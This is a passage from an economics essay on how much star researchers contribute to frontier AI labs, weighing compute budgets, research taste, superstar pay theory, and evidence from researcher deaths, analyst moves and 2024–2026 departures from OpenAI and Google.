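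The costs left after compute include more than pay, such as fees to the cloud companies that resell Anthropic's models. But pay is clearly large. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*, stock-based pay alone came to $2.2 billion in that half-year, which is more than a third of the estimated bill for research and training compute. The $2.2 billion excludes a class of share awards that the company would begin to expense only when it listed. If it had listed at the end of June, it would have recorded another $2.9 billion for them.

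All these figures suggest that labs expect more from a 1% increase in compute than from a 1% increase in staff. But they describe the average employee, and a budget can show how much better the best researchers are only if their pay reflects the difference.

### Research taste

Whitfill and Wu measure H by headcount, so a hundred mediocre researchers count the same as a hundred excellent ones. They list this among the paper's limitations. Researcher quality could naturally enter their formula through the number x, which they treat as fixed. This number measures how far researchers can trust results from small models, and judging that is a large part of research taste. Someone who can tell from a small test whether an idea will work at full size gives the lab more useful experiments from the same chips.

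If x can vary, better judgement can greatly increase research effort even when experiments are so scarce that hiring more researchers adds almost nothing. For the lab with an elasticity of 0.1 and twice as many researchers as its experiments need, doubling its staff again would raise research effort by 0.02%. If its researchers instead learned to get the same information from models half the size, the lab could run twice as many useful experiments, and research effort would rise by 85%.

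That judgement can affect a lot of spending. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on final training runs. The other $4.5 billion paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. Anyone who could save a tenth of that by avoiding pointless experiments would free about $450 million a year. Final runs also accounted for a minority of R&D compute spending at MiniMax (22.6%) and Z.ai (12.3%), so the opportunity isn't limited to the largest lab.

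A lab may not need many people with excellent taste, because once one person has worked out a reliable way of extrapolating from small models, every team in the lab can use it. A second person with the same insight adds little, as with the second superstar in Epoch AI's ten-experiment lab. A second person whose judgement differs adds more, because the two can catch each other's mistakes.

The value of taste also depends on how much structure the problem has. *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds* (Cunningham, 2025) compares the space of possible innovations to a landscape that nobody can see. If the height at every point is random, the only way to find a peak is to keep testing. If the landscape has structure, results in one place are informative about other places, and careful thought can replace some of the tests. Cunningham was writing about AI's effect on innovation, but the argument applies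 equally to clever people.

AI research has at least some structure. Performance changes fairly smoothly with scale, which is why there are rules for dividing compute between model size and data. But the error that Chinchilla corrected shows that even very good researchers may need expensive experiments to discover that they drew the wrong conclusions from cheap ones.

A commenter under *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* argued that people acquire research taste mostly by running experiments. If so, compute that looks like a substitute for good researchers over one year may produce them over five, and a lab with few chips will find it harder to train replacements for the people it loses.

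### The slow corporation

Besides the normal lab and its slower, smaller counterpart, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine a third company with far more researchers and far more time. All three have the same total amount of computing, 10 million chip-years on Nvidia's H100:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
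| Quality | the median at a frontier lab | the mix at a frontier lab that has grown fast | the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

They guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. By analogy, they expect AutomatedCorp, a lab whose researchers are AIs, to progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and their best guess is 20 times. The step from NormalCorp down to SlowCorp is the relevant one for human researchers, because it removes everyone above the median. NormalCorp has a core of about 300 experienced people and perhaps a fifth of the best 1,000 in the world, while most of its other staff are typical tech employees.

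SlowCorp also has a fifth of the staff and a fiftieth of the time, so anyone who expects it to fail may just think a week is too short. Isolating the value of top researchers would require keeping the 4,000 people and the full year, and lowering only the best to the median level. Greenblatt and Lifland don't offer a guess for that case. They concede that a few very good researchers might matter a lot while additional ones matter much less, in which case the loss from removing the best would be larger than the gain from making everyone else as good.

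Greenblatt and Lifland also consider a version of the complements argument. A wheat farm with a hundredth of its usual water will lose most of its crop, but a hundred times as much water won't increase the crop much. Similarly, labs that have already balanced staff against compute might lose a lot with far fewer researchers but gain little with far more. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that this makes much difference. The compute available for research has grown by more than seven orders of magnitude since AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that started the current boom, and they take this as evidence that labs don't depend on a specific ratio of researchers to compute.

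A commenter replied that near-frontier experiments are the scarce input and that their number hasn't grown in the same way. This is the choice between Whitfill and Wu's two measures. Someone else in the thread suggested that a lab could aim for a smaller model and run many experiments close to that size. For the automated lab, this might mean giving up about three orders of magnitude in training compute, equivalent to a little over four years of algorithmic progress. That may be tolerable for a lab progressing 20 times as fast as today's, but a human lab that fell four years behind would no longer be at the frontier.

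The reply was that some ideas can't be tested on small models. Researchers could hardly have developed tool use or reasoning models through experiments on a model the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, because a model that weak would fail whether the idea was good or bad. If many of the remaining ideas also need large models, better taste won't let researchers run smaller experiments, and even the best will have to wait for chips.

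### Ideas out of reach

More researchers may also fail to help because they all find the same things. One commenter on the slow-corporation essay suggested that 1,000 research groups working in parallel might produce the same 20 insights 50 times. The simple apple-picking formula has this kind of diminishing return, but it lets every picker eventually reach every apple. The full version in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) places some apples too high for some pickers to reach.

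Their low pickers are AI agents and their high pickers are humans, but the algebra works equally well for ordinary and top researchers. Let h be the share of ideas that ordinary researchers can reach, O their search effort and S the search effort of the top researchers, who can reach everything. Then:

*Share of ideas left = h × e^(−S − O) + (1 − h) × e^(−S)*

Suppose ordinary researchers can reach 70% of the ideas. One unit of effort from ordinary researchers and one from top researchers together find 79% of all the ideas. Ten units of ordinary effort alone find 70%, and hiring more ordinary researchers cannot raise that share. In the mixed team, doubling the ordinary effort raises the total from 79% to 85%, while doubling the top researchers' effort raises it to 92%. If the top researchers leave the original mixed team, the total falls from 79% to 44%.

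Tadepalli makes the same objection to models that reduce research to a single total of effort. These models imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli rightly finds this implausible. But the apple-picking model avoids this conclusion by assuming that some ideas are out of reach for less able researchers, and the claim about top researchers depends on how many such ideas there are and how valuable they are.

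Cunningham and Shetty's best evidence on this is the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small model to the level of GPT-2 in the shortest time. Since May 2024, contestants have set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4. The ideas that were hardest to reach in this contest didn't save the most time. Cunningham and Shetty count Muon, a new method of updating a model's weights during training, among the contributions that took real insight, and it cut the time by 21%. Combining several known techniques gave a 32% speed-up, and importing a faster implementation of attention from another project gave 30%.

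Muon's importance comes more from its later adoption by other developers for much larger models, including the trillion-parameter Kimi K2. We can't tell from the contest how many people could have invented it, or how many good ideas were never tried elsewhere. Cunningham and Shetty's formula also leaves out any shortage of computing power, which is reasonable for a contest where a full run took about half an hour when Muon appeared. At a frontier lab, someone would first have had to decide that an unproven method deserved computing time.

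## What very high pay does and does not show

A researcher could earn 600 times as much as another while being only slightly better at research, even though individual pay looks like better evidence of what the best researchers add than lab budgets, which describe the average employee. Epoch AI's ballpark figures put the gap at about that size, with an AI postdoc earning about $50,000 a year and a superstar at a frontier lab earning more than $30 million.

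### What researchers earn

The low end of Epoch AI's range, for postdocs, comes from survey data, while the high end, for superstars, comes from news reports about a few people. Better records exist for pay between those extremes. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) matched people who had published AI papers to US Census earnings records and followed 42,000 researchers between 2001 and 2021. American employers also have to state a salary when they sponsor a foreign worker's H-1B visa, and Mint's *Anthropic's lowest-paid H-1B hire still earns over ₹1 crore, filings show* and Dagens' *OpenAI salaries revealed* list the ranges. For company-wide figures, Fortune (2026) repeats a Wall Street Journal figure for OpenAI's average stock awards, and Hale (2026), in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, gives Anthropic's personnel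 cost for one quarter.

| Group | Pay per year | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| US academic AI researchers, top 1% (2021) | $392,000 | earnings, in 2015 dollars |
| US industry AI researchers, top 1% (2021) | $1.94 million | earnings, including vested stock, in 2015 dollars |
| OpenAI research scientists (2025) | $245,000 to $685,000 | base salary only |
| Anthropic technical staff (fiscal 2026) | $134,000 to $1.38 million | base salary only |
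| All OpenAI staff (2025) | $1.5 million on average | stock only |
| All Anthropic staff (2026) | about $1.3 million on average | one quarter's personnel cost, times four |

None of these figures shows what a top researcher earns today. The Census figure comes closest, but it predates ChatGPT and excludes unexercised options. It is also the threshold for the top 1%, so the average within that group is higher. The data include about 18,000 AI researchers in industry for 2011–2021, so at most about 180 earned more than the threshold.

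The visa filings leave out stock, which made up about 70% of Anthropic's personnel expense in the first half of 2026, going by figures from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) and NDTV Profit. Anthropic also uses the title "member of technical staff" so broadly that the person on $1.38 million could be a senior executive. The company averages cover recruiters and lawyers as well as researchers. Anthropic's average is likely to rise, because at the end of June the company had $26.8 billion of stock awards still to record as an expense, or about $5 million for each person it employed in September.

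The figures that made headlines are much less reliable. In the summer of 2025, reports of $100 million signing bonuses spread while Meta was recruiting for its new lab. The Israeli business paper Calcalist mentions reported packages of hundreds of millions of dollars, and in some cases as much as $1 billion. Altman said publicly that Meta was making big offers. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that they were real and called them cheap compared with the value a company creates. But Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, denied that anyone had received a $100 million signing bonus and said the figure lumped together different kinds of pay (宁, 2026, *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*).

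The packages also cover several years. According to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, Meta offered a signing bonus, a salary and stock that typically depended on performance and could take more than the usual four years to vest. The article names a group of recruits and says Meta offered none of them $300 million. A package of that size would come to $75 million a year over four years, or $50 million a year over six, and anyone who left early could forfeit part of it.

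Reports from China disagree about how much the highest-paid AI specialists earn. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) puts annual packages for elite specialists at up to 20 million yuan ($2.8 million). 华尔街见闻 reported in September that a few people on each company's model team could get more than 100 million yuan (about $14 million), and that each large company had another 10 to 20 people earning more than 10 million yuan. The two accounts would be consistent if the 20 million figure describes this second group, but both depend partly on what headhunters tell reporters.

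### Small differences and large markets

In 1981 the economist Sherwin Rosen tried to explain why a few performers earn far more than others when audiences can barely tell them apart. His answer, the superstar effect, needs two conditions, which the Minneapolis Fed's *Perfectly competitive superstars* describes. First, lesser talent must be a poor substitute for greater talent, so that several mediocre singers don't add up to one great one. Second, one person's work must be able to reach many buyers at little extra cost, as a recording does.

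Suppose listeners value the best singer's performance at $10.10 and the second-best singer's at $10. If both can only sing live, and each fills a hall of 500, they earn $5,050 and $5,000. Now suppose they can sell recordings to 10 million people, each of whom buys only one, and copies cost nothing to make. Even if the second singer cuts the price almost to zero, the best singer can charge nearly ten cents more and take every customer. The best singer earns about $1 million and the other earns nothing, though their voices haven't changed. Real audiences have varied tastes and buy more than one record, so runners-up do earn a living. Epoch AI's comparison of occupations fits the general pattern. An actor at the 90th percentile earns 4.2 times as much as the median actor, while the ratio for truck drivers is 1.4.

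In May 2026, Epoch AI argued that AI researchers meet both conditions. OpenAI serves nearly a billion ChatGPT users with a handful of models, so one person's improvement can reach all of them. A lab that is short of computing power can't replace good judgement with more people. In Epoch AI's example of a ten-experiment lab, the superstar finds three insights and a very good colleague finds two. If the third insight were worth $30 million, the lab could afford to pay the superstar up to $30 million more than the colleague, who is two-thirds as good.

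The argument is weaker if labs can get the same insight without hiring a superstar. If five ordinary researchers on $1 million each could find it together, the lab would have no reason to pay a superstar more than $5 million for it. How well more researchers can substitute for better ones depends on how scarce experiments are, and existing estimates of the elasticity of substitution don't settle the question. Research ideas are also easier to copy than a singer's voice. An improvement may reach a billion users, but if rivals reproduce it within months, the lab that paid for it gets only a short head start.

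### One per cent of $10 billion

The same logic applies to a research budget. Suppose a lab spends $10 billion a year on experiments and gets at least that much value from them. If the experiments would be worth 1% more under one research director than under another, choosing the better director is worth about $100 million a year to the lab. A budget of this size is realistic, since Tom's Hardware's estimate of Anthropic's compute spending on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026 works out to nearly $12 billion a year.

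| Annual spending on experiments | Value of making them 1% better |
|---|---|
| $100 million | $1 million |
| $1 billion | $10 million |
| $10 billion | $100 million |
| $50 billion | $500 million |

The person has the same ability in every row. Actual pay has climbed as the industry has grown. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* gives staffing costs of about $345,000 per employee at DeepMind in 2014, top pay of $500,000 by 2017, and packages above $700,000 for top software engineers around 2023. These figures measure different things, so they show only a rough trend. In China, an algorithm researcher quoted in the article that 华尔街见闻 carried said the minimum an ordinary researcher would accept had doubled in a year, from about 1 million yuan to 2 million. Their ability is unlikely to have doubled in that time.

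Akcigit and colleagues have stronger evidence, because they follow the same people from job to job. Three years after moving from a university to industry, AI researchers earned 63% more than similar researchers who had moved between universities. The gap for scientists in general was 23%. Some of the extra pay may make up for lost academic freedom, and some may reflect the more valuable work researchers can do with a company's chips, neither of which requires them to have become more able.

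The $100 million is the most the lab would pay for the improvement, and the researcher may get much less. If the only rival spends $2 billion on experiments, a 1% improvement is worth $20 million to that rival, so the larger lab needs to offer only slightly more than $20 million. Pay also depends on the next-best candidate. If someone else could make the $10 billion of experiments 0.9% better, the best person would be worth only $10 million more to the lab than that candidate.

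### Other reasons to pay so much

Some of the money may buy information. Top researchers remember the results of expensive experiments that competitors haven't run, and 华尔街见闻 describes Chinese companies hiring people to get their former employers' training "recipes". Somebody who knows that a $20 million experiment will fail can save a new employer that money by saying so. This knowledge makes the person valuable, but it is little evidence of how well they would choose the next experiment.

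Epoch AI also points out that many stars manage teams. Noam Brown, one of OpenAI's best-known researchers, recently described his job as "manager at OpenAI". A manager's pay partly reflects what the rest of the team produces.

The race between labs can push pay higher still. Epoch AI suggests the labs may be competing for a prize worth tens of trillions of dollars a year. If the prize were only $1 trillion in total, raising a lab's chance of winning it by 0.01 percentage points would be worth $100 million. Much of that gain would come at other labs' expense, so a salary that makes sense for the employer could far exceed what the work is worth to society.

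A lab may also pay to keep somebody away from a competitor. 宁 argues that buyers set their bids according to how much they would lose if a rival got the person. Suppose a researcher would earn a lab $20 million, but would cost it $30 million in lost business by working for a rival. The lab should then be willing to pay up to $50 million. In 宁's view, the premium depends more on the position than on the person. When the bottleneck moves elsewhere, people who worked on the old bottleneck lose their premium even if they are as good as ever.

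Famous researchers may help a company raise money, and for a company worth $500 billion, a 0.02% rise in valuation is worth $100 million. This only requires investors to believe in the researcher's ability. Adler (2005), in *Stardom and Talent*, disputes Rosen's view that stars succeed because they are more talented. Adler argues that people prefer artists whom others also know, so early luck can make a star of one of several equally talented artists. Investors who look for familiar names could make some researchers stars in the same way.

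Finally, the labs may be wrong about what researchers are worth, as Epoch AI acknowledges. Competitive bidding makes overpaying more likely. If a researcher is worth $20 million and five labs guess $10 million, $15 million, $20 million, $25 million and $30 million, their guesses are right on average. But the lab with the highest guess wins and pays about $25 million, enough to outbid the next lab.

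These explanations can all be partly true, but they predict different patterns of pay:

| Explanation | Who should get the most | When pay should fall |
|---|---|---|
| Superstar effect | people who choose experiments slightly better than anyone else | research budgets shrink |
| Trade secrets | people coming straight from a lab that is ahead | their knowledge spreads or goes out of date |
| Management | people who run large teams | they go back to working alone |
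| Race for a prize | people at labs close to the lead | one lab pulls far ahead |
| Denying a rival | people whom a close competitor wants | the only other offer comes from outside AI |
| Impressing investors | people with famous names | the company no longer needs to raise money |
| Misjudgement | people whose work the buyer knows least about | an employer has watched them work for a while |

Public evidence can test only a few of these predictions, and only weakly. In Anthropic's visa filings, the highest base salary for technical staff with "manager" in their title was $850,000, compared with $1.38 million for someone without that word in their title. This is slight evidence against management as the main explanation for very high pay, but the filings cover only about 80 roles and exclude stock.

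Some evidence also suggests that the high pay was not purely a misjudgement. OpenAI knew its own researchers better than Meta did, and Calcalist reported that OpenAI gave research and engineering staff one-off bonuses in August 2025, some of them worth several million dollars. So a well-informed employer also thought some of these people were worth millions more. But OpenAI may have been paying to keep them away from Meta, and the bonuses were far smaller than the packages attributed to Meta.

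Testing the role of reputation would require comparing equally able people who differ in visible success. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) make this kind of comparison in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, between authors whose papers a leading conference had accepted and similar authors. They also found, in data on 150,000 computer scientists, that publications at AI conferences predicted moves to top technology firms more strongly than moves to academia. If a frontier lab offered much more to someone whose paper was narrowly accepted by a leading conference than to someone whose paper was narrowly rejected, it would be paying mostly for visible success. Labs could test this more directly with their own records, by checking whether their best-paid researchers had chosen better experiments.

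### From pay back to ability

A very high offer is good evidence that a lab expects something valuable from a researcher and doesn't think it can get the same thing elsewhere for less. When several labs bid for the same person, more than one organization with a lot to lose shares that expectation. This supports the belief that top researchers are scarce, at least in the labs' judgement.

Very high pay doesn't show how much better top researchers are than others. A lab could rationally pay someone $100 million a year for a 1% improvement to $10 billion of experiments, a 10% improvement to $1 billion, or a doubling of the value of $100 million. It could also pay that much to learn a secret or to hurt a rival. Pay doesn't put an upper limit on ability either. A researcher who made $10 billion of experiments 10% better would be worth $1 billion a year to the lab, but might earn only $30 million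 if no other lab could offer more.

Some researchers may be 10 times as productive as their peers, but a salary 10 or 100 times the norm can't prove it. Epoch AI notes that the reason for the pay gap would matter if top researchers could be simulated in software. If stars earn 100 times as much because they are 100 times better, simulating one could speed up research far more than simulating an average colleague. If most of the gap comes from the superstar effect, the extra gain could be much smaller.

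## What happens when labs gain or lose star researchers

A researcher's salary reflects what a lab expects them to contribute. Their actual contribution should show in the lab's work after they arrive or leave, but researchers don't move at random. People tend to leave labs that are in trouble, so a lab that declines after losing a star might have declined anyway. In other sciences, economists have avoided this problem by studying losses unrelated to how the research was going.

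### Deaths and dismissals

The cleanest evidence comes from sudden deaths. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010) studied 112 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly while still doing research, at an average age of 57. They traced 5,267 of these scientists' co-authors on the staff of American medical schools, and matched nearly all of them to similar researchers whose eminent co-author had not died. They compared the two groups' publications, giving more weight to papers in widely cited journals.

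After a star died, collaborators' output fell by 5% to 8% and never recovered. The decline took three or four years to become clear, perhaps because collaborators were still working on the star's last ideas and grants typically ran for three to five years. Azoulay and colleagues also looked for signs that the decline came mainly from losing the star's connections. Collaborators of stars with ties to the main government funder did no worse than the others, but those who worked on subjects close to the star's own did worse, which suggests that they had lost a source of ideas.

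The average star had 47 of these collaborators, so a 5% to 8% loss per collaborator adds up to the output of roughly two to four average collaborators, in addition to the loss of the star's own papers.

A frontier lab could lose more or less than this. The loss could be larger because a star at a lab may be deciding what dozens of colleagues currently work on, whereas the collaborators had last written a paper with the star nine years before the death, on average. But a lab can put somebody else in charge the next day, which nobody can do for a scattered group of professors. A researcher who resigns also usually goes to a competitor, so the old lab may lose some of its lead as well as some of its output.

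A star's absence can help a field. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) found that after a star scientist died, collaborators published less in the star's field, but people who had never worked with the star published markedly more. The newcomers drew on different earlier work, and their papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. They seem to have been reluctant to challenge the star while the star was alive. A star's departure from a lab could similarly make room for other researchers' ideas, especially if the star had a say in who got computing power.

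Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, compared how losing scientists and losing facilities affected German university departments. The Nazi government dismissed many scientists, and Allied bombing later destroyed some of the buildings where their colleagues worked. Losing 10% of its scientific staff lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations and did lasting damage, while losing 10% of its facilities lowered output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the department recovered. The loss of star scientists was particularly harmful.

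The German comparison of researchers with buildings doesn't show that researchers matter four times as much as computing power to an AI lab, because German science in the 1930s needed much less equipment than AI research does. MiniMax and Z.ai both spent far more on research computing than on staff. The difference in recovery between lost buildings and lost researchers is more likely to apply to AI labs. A lab that loses a data centre can build or rent another if it has the money, but it may not find anyone who can replace a lost research group. Even for recovery, the German case is extreme, because the dismissals removed many people at once and the government kept excluding others like them.

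### Stars who change employers

Deaths and dismissals show what an employer loses. The best-known evidence on what the next employer gains comes from Wall Street. In *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars*, Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria (2004) followed 1,052 stock analysts at 78 American investment banks from 1988 to 1996. All had been ranked in a magazine's annual poll of professional investors. Analysts who changed banks usually kept the same industry, clients and city, so the main change was the bank.

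When star stock analysts moved to another investment bank, their performance fell by about 20% on average and had not returned to its old level five years later. The hiring bank's share price fell by an average of 0.74% when it announced a star's arrival, an average loss to shareholders of about $24 million. About 36% of the stars left their new bank within three years, and another 29% left in the two years after that.

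The fall in performance varied widely around the average. A later paper, *Can They Take It With Them?* (Groysberg, Lee and Nanda, 2008), found the steepest falls among analysts who moved to weaker firms and those who moved alone. Analysts who moved to a comparable firm did worse for two years and then recovered. Those who moved to a stronger firm, or who brought colleagues with them, showed no significant fall.

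These analysts chose when to move, so the study is weaker evidence than the studies of deaths. Some may have left because they sensed that they were at their peak, and would have declined wherever they worked. But that does not easily explain why those who moved with their colleagues avoided the decline. The pattern fits better with the idea that part of a star's performance depends on the firm and the team.

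How these findings apply to AI labs depends on what makes a lab "stronger". If the Wall Street pattern holds, a researcher who moves from Google to OpenAI, two of the best-equipped labs in the world, might have a poor year or two and then recover. A researcher who leaves a leading lab for a rich company with worse models gets plenty of chips but loses the colleagues and software that made the earlier work possible. The analyst studies don't provide a way to weigh access to chips against the loss of colleagues and software.

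Hiring a star can also hurt existing staff. IESE Insight, a business school's magazine, describes research by Fabrizio Ferraro and Matteo Prato, who also studied financial analysts. They argue that a new star draws resources away from lower-status colleagues, whose performance then suffers. This problem could be worse at an AI lab that is short of computing power. If a lab can run only ten large experiments at a time and promises a new star four of them, everyone else shares six. The star's high pay is then justified only if the star gets more from those four experiments than the existing staff would have.

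### Knowledge that stays behind

People who change jobs leave behind much of what made them effective. An analyst who left Merrill Lynch for a smaller bank told Groysberg and colleagues about spending three days trying to get information that an assistant at Merrill would have got in under an hour. Their article also cites a study of 2,086 mutual fund managers, which attributed 30% of a fund's performance to the manager and 70% to the institution.

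When a researcher leaves, the lab keeps property such as software and data. It also keeps the remaining staff's tacit knowledge, which is know-how that documents, code and model weights do not fully record, often because it is hard to write down and sometimes because nobody has thought to. In biology, Azoulay and colleagues note, new techniques often remain partly tacit until long after their discovery, and tight-knit research teams pass them on in person. At an AI lab, an engineer may know that one kind of wobble in the training curve is harmless and that another means the run will fail. A colleague may know which of the lab's internal tests tend to score bad models too highly.

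Tacit knowledge is one reason for a lab to hire a star researcher, since reading a rival's papers is no substitute for it. But much of it concerns the old lab's own systems and is of little use elsewhere. Knowledge of a rival's experimental results is useful immediately, while knowing how to get the best from its training software doesn't help until the new lab has something similar.

A team's knowledge is also divided among its members. Suppose one person chooses good experiments, another makes them run on thousands of chips, and a third notices when the results are wrong. If only the first person leaves, the new employer gets someone who can choose good experiments but can't make them run at that scale. Hiring all three avoids this problem, which may be why analysts who moved with colleagues kept up their performance.

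Anthropic is the best example in AI. Former OpenAI researchers founded it in 2021, and it became one of the world's leading AI companies (Lacsina, 2026, *The AI talent war just escalated*). The founders had already worked together on large models and left as a group. Their success shows that a small team can take enough knowledge with it to build a new frontier lab. It doesn't show how often this works, since people rarely write about start-ups that failed. Anthropic also raised billions of dollars and hired thousands of people, so its founders account for only part of its success.

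### OpenAI after 2024

No study of AI labs isolates the effect of losing a star researcher as well as the study of sudden deaths does in biomedicine. There are only a few frontier labs, each releases a handful of important models a year, and researchers leave for different reasons. Even an effect as large as the one in biomedicine would be almost impossible to detect. A lab whose progress slowed by 8% for a year would end that year about one month behind, and a postponed product launch could easily hide a delay that small.

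Recent cases can therefore only rule out large effects. OpenAI lost much of its senior leadership in 2024. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and its chief scientist, left in May and started Safe Superintelligence. Mira Murati, its chief technology officer, left in September and later started Thinking Machines Lab. If OpenAI's position at the frontier had depended on these two, it should have fallen behind within a year or two. More than two years later, it is still one of the leading labs.

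This is decent evidence that OpenAI could survive without them, but poor evidence that they contributed little. OpenAI was hiring quickly and buying much more computing power at the same time, and either could have offset the loss. It also released o1, its first reasoning model, four months after Sutskever left, and some of the work behind it must have begun while he was still there. Sutskever had also backed the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023, so he may have stopped contributing much some time before he left.

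Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence, both founded by famous researchers, show what such people can do without a large institution. Neither company has overtaken OpenAI, and both have had trouble keeping people. *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, an Axios article from the summer of 2026, reports that Thinking Machines had lost four of its co-founders within a year. One of them, Lilian Weng, was reportedly returning to OpenAI. Safe Superintelligence had lost its chief executive to Meta. But both companies are young and had far fewer chips than OpenAI, so a lack of computing power explains their position about as well as a lack of colleagues does.

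### Meta's hiring campaign

After its Llama 4 models disappointed many developers in April 2025, Meta tried to reach the frontier by hiring researchers from other labs. That summer it made very large pay offers to researchers at OpenAI, Google and elsewhere, and the recruits joined a new superintelligence group under Alexandr Wang.

The closest precedent for Meta's hiring in the Wall Street research is Prudential Securities, which set out in 1987 to become one of the top investment banks within four years. It hired 30 senior bankers and 12 star analysts in five months, paying more than any other firm and not tying the money to performance. It soon ran up losses, stopped recruiting analysts by 1988 and fired a quarter of the stars it had hired. Meta's stock awards, by contrast, typically did depend on performance.

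Axios reports that several of Meta's prized recruits also left soon after joining, some of them for OpenAI. This fits the high turnover among star analysts, though a few well-publicised exits don't show what share of recruits left. Those who left may still have been worth hiring, since a researcher who explains how a rival trains its models might earn their pay in nine months.

It is hard to judge the campaign by the quality of Meta's later models. Groysberg and colleagues observed that banks usually hired stars when the banks' own shares were doing badly. Meta similarly hired after a poor result, and companies tend to improve after an unusually poor result whether or not their new staff are any good. Meta's computing power was also growing, so a much better model could be due to the stars, the chips or both. According to Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers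 Is Bad*, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together spent $380 billion on AI in 2025 and expected to spend $650 billion in 2026.

A mediocre model from Meta would be just as hard to interpret. Analysts who moved to a comparable firm took two years to recover, so a model released in the first year or so might be too early to show what the recruits could do. And if Altman was right that Meta had failed to get OpenAI's "top people", the campaign tested the effect of hiring researchers below that level.

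The results would be more informative if Meta's spending on computing had stayed flat, or if a similar company had bought the same number of chips without hiring the researchers. Meta itself could learn more by comparing projects led by new recruits with projects of the same size led by existing staff.

### Google in June 2026

Google lost two of its most famous researchers within a few days. Noam Shazeer, who had helped invent the Transformer and co-led the Gemini models, announced that he was moving to OpenAI. On 19 June, John Jumper, who had shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, announced that he was moving to Anthropic after nearly nine years at Google DeepMind. Two of his AlphaFold 2 co-authors, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, followed him to Anthropic on 24 June, according to Enterprise DNA (2026), a less established source.

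If that report is right, Anthropic hired part of a team. On the evidence from Wall Street, this makes Jumper more likely to do well at Anthropic and makes Google's loss more serious than a single resignation would have been. But Anthropic had not said what Jumper would work on, and a team that excelled at predicting protein structures may not be as good at something else.

Shazeer has left Google twice, which allows an unusual comparison of the company with and without him. He first left in 2021 and co-founded the start-up Character.AI. Google brought him back in August 2024 through a deal with that company, and he stayed for less than two years.

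During Shazeer's first absence, Google's researchers still made a major discovery, which DeepMind published in its 2022 Chinchilla paper. DeepMind was then separate from the part of Google where Shazeer had worked, so this may only show that a company of Google's size doesn't depend on one group. Gemini improved after he came back, but so did every other leading model. By then Google had also merged its two main AI labs and learned from OpenAI's work on reasoning.

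The second absence has been too short to show much. Google had released Gemini 3.5 Flash only weeks before the departures and would already have been working on its successors. Google DeepMind was still a frontier lab at the end of 2026, but that is weak evidence about the effect of the departures, because hardly anyone would have predicted an immediate collapse. In biomedicine, the effects of losing a star took three or four years to appear. AI research moves faster, but even a third of that time would run into the summer of 2027.

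If Gemini falls behind, Shazeer and Jumper's departures may have caused it, or they may have left because they already expected it to fall behind.

### The fall in Alphabet's shares

American markets were closed on the Friday of Jumper's announcement. On Monday 22 June, shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell by as much as 7%, according to Quartz (2026). IBTimes UK's *Google Loses Top AI Talent to Rivals* reported that they closed about 5% down, a loss of roughly $264 billion in market value and the steepest one-day fall since May 2025.

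Other technology shares fell the same day, with Meta, Amazon and Microsoft losing between 2.3% and 4.7% (The Straits Times, *S&P 500, Nasdaq close lower, dragged by Alphabet and megacap tech*, 2026). Investors were questioning how much these companies were spending on AI, and expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates.

Economists deal with this by subtracting the fall in similar investments, which leaves the part specific to one company. A loss of $264 billion at 5% implies that Alphabet was worth about $5.3 trillion beforehand, so the remainder is easy to put into dollars:

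| Comparison | Fall on 22 June | Alphabet's extra fall | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 0.37% | 4.6 points | $245 billion |
| Nasdaq Composite | 1.32% | 3.7 points | $194 billion |
| The least affected of Meta, Amazon and Microsoft | 2.3% | 2.7 points | $143 billion |
| The most affected of the three | 4.7% | 0.3 points | $16 billion |

The last figure is practically zero, given that 5% is rounded. Meta, Amazon and Microsoft are probably the best comparison, since they were also spending heavily on AI. But Alphabet's news may have lowered their share prices too, in which case subtracting their losses removes part of the effect the calculation is meant to measure. Bill Northey, an investment director at US Bank, said these shares tend to trade together from day to day.

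The remainder also includes the effect of other bad news about Alphabet. Financial Express' *Why Google lost $270 bn in a day* (2026) calls the departures the trigger, but says investors were really worried about money. Alphabet had raised $141 billion since October to pay for AI, and its free cash flow in the first quarter was 47% lower than a year earlier. IBTimes UK's *Google Stock Dips as Alphabet Loses Top AI Talents* also cites legal and regulatory pressure. Alphabet also owned nearly 5% of SpaceX, whose shares dropped 16.4% that Monday. This explains little of Alphabet's decline, since the stake would have lost about $8 billion for every $1 trillion SpaceX was worth before the drop.

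On the Sunday, the Wall Street Journal had published an interview in which Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, suggested that AI models were becoming commodities. If one company's model is about as good as another's, it matters less who employs the people who can make a slightly better one. Commoditization would therefore make the departures less worrying, although news reports list the two together as if one worry added to the other.

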